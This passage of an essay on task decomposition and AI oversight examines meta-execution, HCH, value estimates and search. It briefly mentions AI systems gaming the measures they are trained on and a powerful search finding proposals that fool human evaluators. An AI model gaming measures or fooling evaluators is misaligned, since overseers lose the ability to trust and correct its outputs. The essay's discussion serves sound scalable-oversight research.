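# Asking "What Should Be Tried Next?": Whether Strategy Questions Make Open-Ended Search Easier

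## Open-ended search and workers with little time

Task decomposition means splitting a problem into smaller problems that separate workers can solve. Since about 2016 it has been the basis of a research programme in AI safety, which aims to get trustworthy answers to hard questions from people or AI models who each see a small piece of the question and have a few minutes to spend on it. But there are problems that nobody knows how to split, because nobody yet knows which approach will work. One proposal is to split the search for an approach instead, by asking workers which approach looks promising, what has failed so far and what to try next. Researchers disagree about whether those questions are any easier than the original problem.

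### Problems with an obvious split, and problems without one

Multiplication is easy to break into subquestions. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey from a research non-profit, describes a worker who has to find 351 × 5019. The worker asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950, then asks for the sum of those two and the one remaining 5,019, which is 1,761,669. Different people can answer the three subquestions without speaking to each other. This works because of the distributive law, (300 + 50 + 1) × 5019 = 300 × 5019 + 50 × 5019 + 5019. The worker knows the law before starting, and it holds for any pair of numbers, so no answer to a subquestion can show that it was the wrong one to ask.

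Proofs are harder to split. *Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) discusses a small fact about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Suppose that two points v and x each have n lines, that no point has more, and that no line joins v to x. If x is deleted, the largest number of lines at any point is still n. A person can see that this is true because v keeps all its lines and deleting a point never gives another point a new one. The human-written proof for Rocq, a program that checks proofs step by step, has more than 25 commands. Someone who read only the statement would not know that the argument has those two halves, let alone which smaller facts each half needs.

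Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 eight times for a complete proof of one lemma. All eight attempts had the right outline, but Rocq rejected them because the model cited supporting facts that did not exist, left gaps or got the notation wrong. The strategy was the easy part here, though one lemma is weak evidence about proofs in general. In their system, Quarry, a language model proposes several ways to split a theorem into pieces, and Rocq checks that each split would prove the theorem if its pieces held. Quarry then ranks the splits by how hard their pieces look. The order matters because a split is only as easy as its hardest piece, and trying to prove each piece can take up to 30 seconds of a ten-minute total. Quarry proved 55%, 52% and 16% of the theorems in three collections, 7 to 13 percentage points more than the best rival. That gain comes from splitting and ranking combined.

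Sometimes the pieces of a problem become clear only after an attempt to solve it fails. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a prover for Lean, another proof checker, that first attempts the whole proof. If that fails, the prover writes a sketch containing named intermediate claims, treats each claim as a separate problem, and repeats the procedure on any claim that is still too hard.

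Choosing moves well matters because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step. If a proof takes ten steps and each step offers ten plausible moves, there are ten billion (10^10) sequences to try. Advice that reliably rules out half the moves at each step leaves fewer than ten million (5^10), about a thousandth as many. In *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2017) set out to examine how people shrink the search on a few example problems, with the aim of teaching computers to do the same.

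Failed strategies are even harder to detect in research. Ought's example tasks include writing a paper that substantially advances the field of natural language processing. Quarry can detect a failed split within minutes, but a research group may need a year to find out that a direction has failed, and no tool checks research directions the way Rocq checks proofs.

"Open-ended" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* applies the word to tasks where working out what counts as success is part of the job, such as designing a great board game. Finding a proof is open-ended in the sense that matters for search, where anyone with a proof checker can recognise success but nobody knows how to reach it.

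### Why give each worker only minutes

In this line of research, a worker is a person or AI model that handles one small piece of a task in a limited time and sees only what someone shows it. Ought sets the limit at 15 minutes. These are strange limits to put on a competent person, because they prevent much of the learning that comes with time. A worker can't bring weeks of practice to a problem, as a student halfway through a textbook can, and has to rely on what earlier workers wrote down.

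In return, each step may be easier to check. Suppose two experts disagree about whether a patient should have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. One points to the risk of complications, the other to ten years of saved time and money. The patient has no medical training and cannot tell who is right, but can check whether somebody has correctly listed the considerations raised in ten online posts by reading the posts. Ought builds on this with a scheme in which the patient judges answers to the big question using answers to smaller ones, judges those using answers to still smaller ones, and stops at questions that anyone can check.

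Checking steps also helps when results come too late to learn from. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where each observation of long-term results arrives after a ten-year delay. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) raises a further worry that AI systems trained on results will eventually have an incentive to game whatever measures those results.

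OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared two ways of training a model on mathematics problems and found that feedback on each step worked better than feedback on final answers. However, a single model wrote all the steps and could see the whole problem, so the comparison doesn't cover the isolation that makes a worker's task hard.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) came closer, with human raters who judged 3,957 items, including factual claims, unsafe plans and possible deception by AI systems. In one condition, an AI split each item into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Three-person panels were 64.5% accurate with this help and 62.5% without it. On items that the AI alone got wrong, they were 21.8% accurate with help and 36.2% without it, so the panels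 with help caught fewer of the mistakes that oversight is meant to catch. Splitting may not have caused this drop, because on one dataset the AI had filled in 96% of the subtasks before the rater saw them. Mostly reviewing an AI's answers is a poor test of what people can do with a well-chosen subquestion.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a method for tasks that are hard to split into parts. Specialists in different fields each use what they know to rule out wrong answers to the whole task.

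### Amplification, distillation and HCH

The other attraction of small workers is that a group of them can train a model to outperform any one of them. Amplification means calling a weak worker many times to build a system more capable than the worker alone. Paul Christiano, who proposed the scheme, gives the example of a person who has twenty seconds and a weak question-answering program to work out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. The program cannot answer this directly, so the person asks it how to measure solubility. It answers that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and the program gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

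The program contained every fact in that answer, but it could not have produced the answer without the person, who knew what to ask.

Amplified systems are slow because every answer takes several calls, each of which may require several more. Distillation remedies this by training a fast model to imitate the slow system's answers. The fast model then replaces the weak worker, and the cycle repeats. If every question leads to two subquestions, twenty rounds correspond to a tree with about a million workers in its bottom row, but the result takes roughly as much compute to run as one model. This assumes that each round of training faithfully captures what the slower system did.

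Christiano and colleagues tried the cycle on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model has to find distances in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, and it starts by answering at random. To get from x to y, the system queries the model for the first point on the path, which amounts to asking what to do next. It collects two candidates, from the model's own guesses and from random neighbours of x, and checks whether each is a neighbour. If both are, it queries the model for their distances to y and keeps the closer one. At first the distances are as bad as the guesses, but training improves both together. Across the five puzzles, models trained this way learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers.

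So a system can learn to pick next steps without anyone telling it the best ones, at least in a small network. But the researchers wrote a fixed program to split each puzzle, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks. The system can also look up the possible next steps in a network from a short list, and an open-ended problem has no such list. Christiano and his co-authors mention in passing that a sophisticated enough model might also take over finding useful subquestions.

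HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised tree with no limit on the number of calls, in which a person answers a question by putting subquestions to further copies of the same tree. Nobody can build it, but it sets an upper limit on what amplification and distillation can do, because they only imitate larger and larger trees. For finding proofs, this limit is too generous, since unlimited people with 15 minutes each could check every possible proof up to any given length. A tree with a limited number of calls is the interesting case because it has to search sensibly.

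### Questions about the problem and questions about the search

An object-level question is about the problem itself, such as whether a given number is prime. A strategy question is about how to proceed, such as which approach to try next. The survey by Ought gives a short example of both, in which a worker must estimate how many US dimes would fill a bathtub. The worker asks an object-level question about the volume of a dime (0.34 cubic centimetres) and a strategy question about different ways to approach the task. The worker receives five approaches and has all of them carried out. The boundary between the two kinds of question is a little blurred. For example, asking how to measure solubility seems object-level, but the answer settled what to ask next.

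Trying all five approaches is fine when each takes minutes. When each takes a year somebody has to choose, and the proposal is to put three strategy questions to the workers:

- Which approach looks promising? This calls for a forecast. A value estimate is an estimate of how likely the search below a partial solution or approach is to succeed.
- What has failed? Much of this is record-keeping, but a bare record can mislead. Anyone who noted only that GPT-5.2's outline had failed eight times out of eight would have thrown away the correct plan.
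- What should be tried next? The answer draws on the forecast, the record and the cost of each attempt.

The dispute over these questions goes back at least to 2018, when Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed. In the discussion under *Prize for probable problems*, one commenter asked whether amplification could reproduce creative insight, since people cannot inspect the habits that guide their own searches and so cannot divide them among workers. Another commenter replied that the system could ask how likely a search of each branch was to succeed, and explore the most likely first. In Christiano's meta-execution, workers jointly answer "what should be done?" instead of one worker choosing the action directly, so the choice of a next step also becomes a question for the group.

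One claim is that a worker with little time can answer strategy questions. Another is that these questions contain all of the problem's difficulty, so anyone who could answer them could have solved the problem anyway. For a hard problem, the two claims can't both be true. Both could be false, since choosing an approach might be too hard for someone with 15 minutes and still be only half the work.

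The first disagreement is about whether the chain of questions ends. Ought writes, "Task decomposition is another subtask, after all." This helps if the new subtask is smaller than the old one. According to the regress objection, the chain never ends, because deciding what to try next is itself a problem that needs a strategy.

They also differ on whether choosing a method is easier than solving the problem. Picking the right method from a list of five could take far less work than carrying it out, or it could require doing most of that work first.

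Good choices also depend on knowledge that an experienced mathematician may use without being able to explain it. A worker who sees one page of notes can use only what someone has managed to put into words and teach.

The remaining disagreement is about how long feedback takes. Rocq can reject a bad proof within minutes. If it takes several years to find out whether a research direction is worthwhile, a worker who calls it promising today is guessing, and may learn of the mistake long after the money and effort have been spent.

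## Meta-execution: workers who plan the reasoning itself

In meta-execution, the workers also decide as a group what step to take next. Christiano specified, down to program code, how they pass that question around and answer it in small pieces.

### Messages, pointers and four operations

Workers communicate through messages, which are pieces of text with pointers in them. A pointer is a label that stands for another message, such as #1, or for a worker, such as @1. A worker who receives "What is the smallest element of #1?" must open #1 to see the list, and may then find only the first number and a pointer to the rest. This lets a worker with a few minutes handle a book or a list of a million numbers.

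A run starts from a message such as "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" The first worker sees that line and nothing else. From there, a worker has four possible operations:

- look at the message behind a pointer
- spawn a new worker, who knows nothing about the task yet
- send a message to a worker and read the reply
- reply to whoever asked the question, which ends the worker's own job

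Christiano turned these into typed commands in *alba*, a small program that implements the scheme. Typing "view #3" opens a message, "ask" spawns a worker and sends it a question, and "ask@1" sends a follow-up question to a worker who has already replied. The program is meant to make the proposal precise. Its AI components are stand-ins, and a person at the keyboard can play the worker.

Nobody can change a message once it exists. If a worker asks for the list #1 in sorted order, the reply contains a pointer to a new list, and #1 stays as it was. Workers don't change either. When @7 answers a question, the reply comes from a new version called @8, who remembers the exchange, while @7 can still take another question without remembering the first. Christiano chose this design because a worker who could alter shared notes would have to know who else relied on them. With fixed messages, the worker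 only has to work out which reply would help the sender. Nobody can save a copy of a real person, so Ought suggests giving the written notes to someone else and accepting the loss of whatever the first person had in mind.

The final reply may consist mostly of pointers, so the system must convert it into an output. It asks what text the agent should produce, then what the first character is, then what remains without that character, and so on to the end. Each character has a numerical code. To find it, the system asks whether the number is zero and whether it is even or odd, then halves the number, rounds down, and repeats until it reaches zero. The code for the letter R is 82, which gives the sequence 82, 41, 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1. Writing 0 for each even number and 1 for each odd one, in reverse order, gives 1010010, which is 82 in binary. This is extremely slow, but the system never has to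 interpret a worker's prose. If a worker gives anything other than a plain answer to a yes-or-no question, the system can ask again.

A budget keeps the process finite. In Christiano's example, the first worker starts with a billion operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation. Anyone who sends a question must include part of their budget, and the recipient can return whatever is left. A worker who runs out must reply at once, but can use the reply to request more and explain how they used the budget.

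### The same machinery, one level up

Ought writes the scheme as M(H), where M is the mechanism (the rules for messages, pointers and budgets) and H is a human worker who makes each choice. H receives a context, such as a question and the notes so far, and returns an action, such as a subquestion to ask.

Meta-execution replaces H with a procedure X. When X receives a context, it puts the question "What action should we take in context #1?" to M(H) and returns the answer as its own action. The whole system is therefore M(X), or M(M(H)). Humans still make every elementary choice, but they are now choosing steps in a discussion about what to do. (Soar, an AI architecture from the 1980s, does something similar when it treats a decision it cannot make as a new problem.)

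Workers receive the context through pointers. A request to read a book and explain a character's behaviour may reach them as "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", where #2 is a word that starts with R and continues with further letters. A worker who opens none of these pointers won't know that the task involves a book.

In an online discussion, Donovan asked what the extra level in meta-execution adds to HCH, the idealised tree of workers. His best guess was that an ordinary tree starts from the particular question somebody wants answered, while meta-execution starts from the generic question of what to do next. That is a fair description. In an ordinary tree, the first worker has a few minutes to choose the opening move. Meta-execution makes that choice a question for the group, so the system can use ten operations on it or ten million.

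### The bathtub question, step by step

Ought's question about how many US dimes would fill a bathtub shows how the parts work together. Ought's original example has no budget and stops after five results, so the budget figures, the answers below the top level and the last row of the table are illustrative.

The top worker has 1,000 operations and sees the question, with the label #1. The worker sends four messages in turn:

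| What the recipient sees | What the recipient does | Budget received | Used | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the volume of a US dime? | Replies "0.34 cubic centimetres" | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| What are a few different ways we could approach the task #1? | Opens #1 and replies with #2, a list of five approaches | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| For each approach in #2, apply it to task #1. | Opens #2, passes each approach to another worker and replies with #3, a list of five results | 600 | 171 | 429 |
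| Which result in #3 best answers the task #1? | Opens #1, #3 and each of the five results, then picks one | 100 | 7 | 93 |

Sending the four messages costs 4 operations and the recipients use 179, so the top worker finishes with 817.

Nearly all of the operations come from the third message. Its recipient uses 1 operation to open the list, finds five pointers, and uses 5 more to send the approaches to five separate workers, without needing to read them. Each worker has a budget of 100 operations. Suppose the first approach is to divide the volume of a bathtub by the volume of a dime. The worker who gets it uses 5 operations to open the approach and the task, ask for the two volumes, and ask for the result of the division. For a bathtub that holds 150 litres, the answer is about 441,000 dimes. Three other workers use 20 operations each. The last one tries to find out how much empty space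 poured coins leave between them, uses all 100 operations, and has to reply with a request for more.

Two workers asked for the volume of a dime in this run. The figure was already in the top worker's notes, but no message to the workers below included a pointer to it.

The worker who picks the final answer has a harder job, with four numbers and one request for more budget to consider. The figure of 441,000 is probably too high because it ignores the gaps between the coins, and the only approach that would have measured them did not finish. With 817 operations left, it may be worth giving that approach more of them, or the four numbers may already agree well enough. The rules allow either choice. They don't guarantee a good list of approaches, since the second recipient opened #1, thought for a few minutes, and wrote down whatever came to mind.

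The example so far shows M(H), in which the top worker decided alone to ask for several approaches. Under meta-execution, a group would make that decision. Its first member sees "What action should we take in context #1?", opens #1, and finds a workspace (the page on which one worker's question and notes appear) with question #2, notes #3 and no reply. This member asks one worker whether the notes are empty and another whether #2 calls for an estimate. Both say yes, and the member, who has never seen the word "dime", replies that the next action should be asking for a few ways to approach #2. Once the five approaches arrive, the context changes, and a new group gets the same question about the new context.

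All of this takes many operations. The run above took 183, and if a group used 50 operations to choose each one, the choices alone would take more than 9,000.

### What the extra level buys

The system can avoid some of that work by storing a choice and repeating it whenever a worker would see the same text. The member who recommended asking for a few approaches knew only that the notes were empty and that the question called for an estimate, so the stored choice would also fit a question about the number of piano tuners in Chicago.

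Ought's *Progress update* (December 2018) reports an extreme case of this in a related question-answering program without the extra level. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, worked through the evaluation of two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language built entirely from functions. The program could then use the stored steps to evaluate every later expression in that language with no human involved, including ones that raise numbers to powers and ones that loop forever.

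Systems of this kind are computationally universal, meaning they can run any program. Elkins already knew a procedure for evaluating these expressions and only had to break it into steps. Nobody has such a procedure for an unsolved problem, and universality doesn't guarantee that workers with a few minutes each could find one. Christiano specified how the question "what should be done?" passes from worker to worker, but he relied on the workers to answer it well.

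The budget rules also leave workers to judge how much effort each approach deserves. Giving each of the five approaches 100 operations was a prediction, perhaps a bad one, that they deserved equal effort. Participants in Ought's group experiments had not even settled whether a worker should try to use up a budget or return the part that seemed unlikely to help.

Christiano also had a safety reason for the indirection. An argument might persuade a person to sabotage the group's work, and adding similar people as a check would not help because the argument would persuade them too. If each worker sees only a fragment, it may be harder to target any of them with such an argument. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution could not provide this protection alone, though he still thought the basic approach was plausible.

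In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano accepts that a group working in fragments will lose some human abilities, such as translating French into English. A translator who has absorbed thousands of sentences may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. If no worker is allowed to see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may know no French and have to consult a dictionary.

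An experienced researcher's sense that an approach will work could well be lost in the same way. Christiano hopes that groups of workers limited to simple questions could still reach any level of ability by making good use of outside information, including human expertise, but he leaves open whether they could.

### Who chooses the next workspace

In the bathtub run, a worker who asked a question waited for the answer, so it was always clear whose turn it was. Ought also considered keeping workspaces open after a reply, because otherwise a single bad reply can spoil all the answers that depend on it. Anyone who later gets the workspace can improve the answer. The system then marks the workspaces that depended on the old answer as stale, meaning somebody should look at them again.

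There may be hundreds of workspaces where more effort could help, but no worker can choose among them because each sees only one. Ought's fallback is to cycle through all of them, which might be good enough if the answers only need to become good eventually. But it is a poor way to search, because with 1,000 workspaces and 15 minutes for each, one cycle takes 250 hours of work, perhaps most of it on branches that a sensible person would have dropped.

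This is the question of what to try next, applied to the whole search. In its July *Progress update* (2018), Ought still expected that a human manager could assign the work in its first group experiments. By December this had proved harder than expected, and Ought had replaced the manager with an automatic scheduler. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same workspace at once, spread effort evenly over the main questions, and had subquestions finished before the questions that needed them. These rules are sensible for keeping a team busy, but none involves judging which branch looks promising.

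Groups of seven to ten people used this software in seven one-hour online sessions, mostly to answer reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours, and the groups finished only a few of those they tried. Ought thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and suspected the tests had not yet reached the hard part of the problem. Reading questions come with the relevant text, so they do little to test people's ability to choose between approaches.

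A second set of experiments did not use the tree. Each participant spent ten minutes on a mathematics or programming puzzle and left notes for the next person. One habit that seemed to help was marking the good next steps on a task list, which answers a strategy question in writing. Participants solved only 4 of the 40 puzzles in 281 attempts. This is only weak evidence against the method, because 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts and some participants could not have solved them alone even with unlimited time.

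Ought planned to have workers eventually make the scheduling decisions too, by asking them questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" It expected this kind of reasoning to be critical to whether the whole approach would work. But to answer that question, a worker needs to know something about the other workspaces, and a list of a thousand is too long to read in a few minutes.

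### Reasoning about a search that nobody can see

One remedy is a command that Ought calls "reflect", which gives a worker a pointer to the entire tree of workspaces. The worker can then ask questions about the search as if it were any other large object. Ought's examples include how much of the budget went to each kind of operation, and whether any part of the tree involved searching through more than a million possibilities.

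Questions like these have definite answers, and a computer could find many of them by counting. "What has failed?" is much harder to answer. If the final bathtub answer is far too high, the cause may be a wrong volume, a division error, a poor list of approaches, or the decision not to give more budget to the approach that ran out. One person could read a full run of 183 operations and find the mistake, but for a run of a billion, the group would have to divide the diagnosis among workers who each see a small part of the record.

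Ought concedes that this may be circular. A group that could reason well about large computations could find out why its small steps were failing on hard problems and fix them. But reasoning about a large computation is itself a hard problem, so the group would have to solve it with the same small steps before it had found out what was wrong with them.

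## The case that strategy questions are easier than the problem

A group of workers could escape this circle if at least one strategy question were much easier than the problem it is meant to help solve. William Saunders proposed such a question in 2018, in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*, in reply to Wei Dai, whose doubts about creative insight had started the exchange.

### The comparison with AlphaZero

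Dai was thinking of ideas that arrive suddenly after hours or years of thought. He worried that people can't turn the habits behind such ideas into subquestions.

Christiano first treated this as another case, like translation, of human expertise that amplification might lose. Dai then restated it as a question of competition. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, would presumably one day produce systems that have creative ideas without copying anyone. Dai asked how an amplified system would keep up with them if its workers couldn't explain how they got their own ideas.

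Christiano answered that if reinforcement learning can produce creativity then so can amplification, because the workers can search through the possibilities. Dai objected that this would be exponentially slow. Christiano replied that AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, has the same difficulty. The tree of possible moves is far too large to explore fully, so AlphaZero searches a small part of it and trains a neural network to approximate the result quickly. Then it searches again, using the network to judge the positions where the search stops. If a five-move search relies on a network that imitates another five-move search, it in effect sees about ten moves ahead, and the next round of training builds on that. The search is the amplification step and training the network is the distillation step.

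Another commenter pointed out that in AlphaZero's games, the rules determine the winner without error and the whole board is always visible. Workers who judge an answer from fragments have neither advantage. The commenter suggested removing both from AlphaZero to see whether its training would still converge, which would be a fairer test of the comparison.

### Searching for a string

Saunders described the same cycle for a problem small enough to follow on paper, finding a string of 0s and 1s that passes some test. Each extra digit doubles the number of candidates, so there are 1,024 strings of ten digits and 1,048,576 of twenty. The system starts with strings short enough to search completely. Distillation then trains a faster model on the results, and the model may learn that some parts of the search tree never contain a solution. In the next round the system skips those parts, so it can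 reach longer strings without a full search. The new results then train the next model.

Dai found a gap in this. Suppose the test depends on a second string t, which comes with the problem, and the first digit of the solution is almost always the parity of t (1 if t contains an odd number of 1s, 0 if even). A model trained on ten-digit problems learns to use this rule. Now a worker needs an eleven-digit solution, and splits the job by asking one copy of the model to search the strings that start with 0 and another to search those that start with 1. The model has learned only about the first digit, which the worker has already fixed, so each copy has to search 1,024 strings. The total is 2,048, the same as without training. The worker can't apply the rule directly either, because it is inside the model, where the worker can't read it.

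Saunders addressed this by having the model learn to answer one more query, which the worker asks about every branch before searching it: "How likely is the search on [partial solution] to return a complete solution?" The answer is a value estimate, which the model can learn from earlier searches because each completed search shows which branch held the solution. If t is 10110, which has three 1s, the model gives a low estimate for strings that start with 0 and a high one for strings that start with 1, so the worker searches the strings that start with 1 first.

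If the parity rule holds 95% of the time and carries over from ten digits to eleven, the average number of strings checked falls from about 1,025 to about 564. Saunders conceded that the worst case doesn't improve, because a worker who finds nothing in the first branch still has to search the other.

This works even if nobody knows that the parity rule exists. The model turns what it has learned into a number, and a worker with very little time can compare two numbers. Expert habits that nobody can put into words could help in the same way, if a model can learn how they affect the estimate.

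Dai objected that Saunders's query suits only some kinds of knowledge. The model might have learned to run an algorithm G on t, get a list of complete guesses, and check them in order. Such a list doesn't rank the unfinished strings that the query is about.

Saunders replied that the system can keep searching deeper if it carries over enough tricks from short problems to long ones, even if it misses some, and that variations on his query might capture part of the value of the missing tricks. He compared this to AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, which began with a network trained to predict the moves of human experts. The network may not have learned everything the experts knew, but it learned enough to guide a search that played better than the network alone.

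He also suggested that a model able to run G on short problems might learn to run it on longer ones. He said simple deep reinforcement learning was bad at this sort of generalisation, though researchers were designing networks that might do better. Until the underlying model was good enough, an ordinary AI system might be able to solve some problems that an amplified one couldn't.

This second reply probably matters more for Dai's example. A worker can turn G's list into a value estimate by counting how many guesses start with the digits in question. If nine out of ten start with 1, that branch looks better. But the worker can only do this if G already runs on the longer problem.

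Saunders wasn't sure he had fully answered Dai. He suggested looking for a concrete problem that people can solve, but where methods learned on small cases don't work on large ones. Reversing a cryptographic hash, which is designed to be hard to undo, wouldn't count because people can't do that either. The following year, *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed related experiments that would use high-school mathematics to test whether a model that learns to split problems does better than one trained directly on the answers.

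The string example is also convenient because strings come in every length, so there is always a shorter problem to learn from. Many open-ended problems lack this feature. Mathematicians often try small cases first too, but it isn't obvious what a small case of a new scientific theory would be.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

A perfect value estimate would lead straight to the solution, so it can't be much easier to obtain than the solution. Saunders's scheme needs only a much weaker estimate. Suppose a tree has 20 yes-or-no choices and a single solution among its 1,048,576 leaves, the complete strings at the bottom. At each level, the estimate prefers the correct branch 90% of the time, independently of the other levels. Always following the estimate succeeds only if all 20 preferences are correct, which has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%.

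That is very good for checking one leaf in a million, but it usually fails, and then the worker has to decide which choice to undo. In Saunders's procedure, the worker searches the whole of the preferred branch before trying the other. If the estimate is wrong at the first level, the worker checks 524,288 leaves before reaching the correct branch. On average, the worker checks about 105,000 leaves before finding the solution, compared with about 524,000 when choosing branches by tossing a coin. Although the estimate is right nine times out of ten, it makes the search only five times faster.

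William Harvey and Matthew Ginsberg published a better way to use such advice in *Limited Discrepancy Search* (1995). They reasoned that a search with good advice often fails because of a few wrong turns, which may come early or late. The search should therefore first try the leaf that follows all of the advice, then the leaves that depart from it once, then those that depart from it twice.

In the 20-level tree there is 1 leaf with no departures, 20 with one and 190 with two, which makes 211 in total. The solution is among them if the estimate was wrong at most twice:

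0.9^20 + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19 + 190 × 0.1^2 × 0.9^18 ≈ 0.12 + 0.27 + 0.29 = 0.68

Allowing up to four departures means checking 6,196 leaves, about 0.6% of the tree, and succeeds about 96% of the time. The results depend heavily on the accuracy of the estimate:

| Right branch preferred | Success after 1 leaf | After 211 leaves | After 6,196 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
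| 60% | 0.004% | 0.4% | 5% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 4% | 24% |
| 80% | 1% | 21% | 63% |
| 90% | 12% | 68% | 96% |

At 50% the estimate is no better than chance, because checking 0.6% of the leaves finds the solution 0.6% of the time. At 60% it is about nine times better than chance, but the search still nearly always fails. So a worker who can only tell that one approach seems slightly more promising than another doesn't help much in a deep search, unless there is time to check far more leaves.

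The estimates also take time. A search with up to four departures has to compare two branches at 21,699 points, which takes 43,398 queries. If a query takes as long as checking a leaf, the whole search takes about 50,000 steps. If it takes as long as checking 24 leaves, the search takes about as long as checking the entire tree. This is why Saunders wanted the distilled model to answer the query efficiently, without carrying out the search that the query is about.

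It is generous to assume that errors at different levels are independent. An estimate could be right at every level on nine problems out of ten and wrong at every level on the tenth. It would still be right 90% of the time, but checking 6,196 leaves would solve no more problems than checking one.

The estimate may also be least accurate at the top of the tree, where most of the search is still to come. Suppose it is no better than a coin toss for the first four choices and 90% accurate after that. Following it at every choice then succeeds only about 1% of the time, but the search with up to four departures still succeeds 73% of the time. A worker who knows where the estimate is weak can do better with less effort. If the worker tries all 16 routes through the first four levels and allows up to two departures below them, the search checks 2,192 leaves and succeeds 79% of the time.

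### Proposing the branches

In an open-ended problem somebody has to propose the branches, unlike in the string problem, where the next digit is always 0 or 1. Christiano's evidence that workers could do this comes from a kind of game. His opponent names a task that seems hard to split, and he suggests a way to split it, which gives the opponent new subtasks to challenge. Christiano said he had found it very hard to get stuck.

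Dai asked Christiano for a worked example and chose a subtly ambiguous sentence, which says that "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" couldn't sit still for long. To find its meaning, Christiano would cut the sentence in two at every possible place and, for each cut, ask what the two halves might mean, how plausible each meaning was, and then which combinations made sense. The plausibility questions serve the same purpose as Saunders's query, which is to rate the parts of an answer before assembling the whole.

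The method is extremely slow. The sentence has 20 words, and splitting every phrase at every possible point until only single words remain produces more than a billion questions (3^19) about only 210 different phrases. Christiano didn't carry out the whole procedure, and he thought finding the other reading Dai had in mind would require going much deeper, perhaps by searching a large database of text.

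The game is some evidence that a thoughtful person can usually suggest another question. It is weaker evidence that the questions lead to an answer, because the same person suggested the questions and judged whether they would work.

### Why the slow system may not matter

Christiano was less worried about a billion questions than most people would be, because distillation means nobody has to run the whole tree. A less efficient way of splitting the problem may require more rounds of training, but he expected the pace to depend mainly on how quickly the model could learn.

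In *Prize for probable problems* he wrote that he wanted the finished system's overhead, as a proportion of the resources an ordinary AI system uses, to fall towards zero as systems became more complex. He would be pessimistic if the finished system always needed ten times the resources of an ordinary one, and would consider the approach doomed if the overhead grew faster than the ordinary system's resource use.

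Distillation can restore speed only if the model can learn to answer the subquestions. Christiano's condition was that learning all the subtasks shouldn't be much harder than learning the original task. Dai's example of predicting some property of a molecule seems to violate this condition. A neural network might learn to do this directly from examples, but a worker who knows physics would split the task into parts of a quantum-mechanical simulation, and those parts could be much harder to learn.

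Christiano replied that the workers don't have to use the physics. They should find whatever pattern lets the ordinary network make its predictions, even if nobody can explain why it works, and they would then need a separate argument that it was safe to use. The scheme can then still work, but the workers still have to find the pattern. Saunders's query does fairly well by this standard because it adds only one kind of subtask and completed searches provide the answers to train on.

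### Replacing insight with many proposals

Christiano also answered the worry about insight more directly. If people sometimes reach a good idea without knowing how, a system can collect a very large number of ideas, either random or suggested by people, and evaluate them all. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right idea, 3,000 attempts will include it about 95% of the time. This won't help with an idea that no worker could have in the time allowed, unless random search finds it.

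In a later discussion, another participant doubted that the search could be organised. The evaluators would have to cover all the possibilities between them, and it isn't clear how to list the possibilities when a solution involves continuous quantities. Christiano replied that the evaluators could pick at random. This adds surprisingly little work in the 20-level tree, where as many random picks as there are leaves would find the solution 63% of the time, and three times as many would find it 95% of the time. With continuous quantities, the number of picks needed depends on how close a guess has to be.

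The same participant complained that using brute-force search means giving up on speed. Christiano again answered with distillation, which is reasonable when the search sometimes succeeds. If the search never finds a solution, the model has no success to imitate, which is why Saunders started with short strings.

The participant also said that a failure in one branch of a search may show where to look in another, and that workers who each see only one branch would miss this. Christiano answered that a worker can rerun the other branch as a subquestion, even if that is wasteful. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether a large group of short-lived workers could pass along everything that one person learns during a long search.

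Broad search also makes evaluation harder. Suppose the evaluators accept one in every 1,000 bad proposals. If they check every leaf of the 20-level tree, they accept about 1,049 wrong answers along with the right one. If they check only the 6,196 leaves with up to four departures, they accept about six. A good value estimate therefore saves time and gives the evaluators fewer chances to make a mistake.

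Saunders had noticed that people are similar, in that their habits steer them towards useful and harmless ideas and they give up after a limited search. Eric Langlois, another commenter on *Prize for probable problems*, warned that amplification could easily turn into a search over actions and outcomes, which fails if the human misjudges some of them. The real error rate could be much higher than one in 1,000, because a powerful search may find exactly the proposals that fool the evaluators.

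Christiano agreed that he had only reduced the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of evaluating one securely. He thought this was progress because the group evaluating a proposal can be much larger than the search that produced it. He also expected that any searching the evaluators had to do would be easier than the search they were checking, so the process wouldn't be circular.

This argument is strongest for formal proofs, since the proof checker Rocq is no more likely to accept an invalid proof after a million bad attempts than after one. It is weaker for proposals for new research programmes, because the people evaluating them may need the same insight that the argument assumes they can do without.

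## The case that the difficulty only moves up a level

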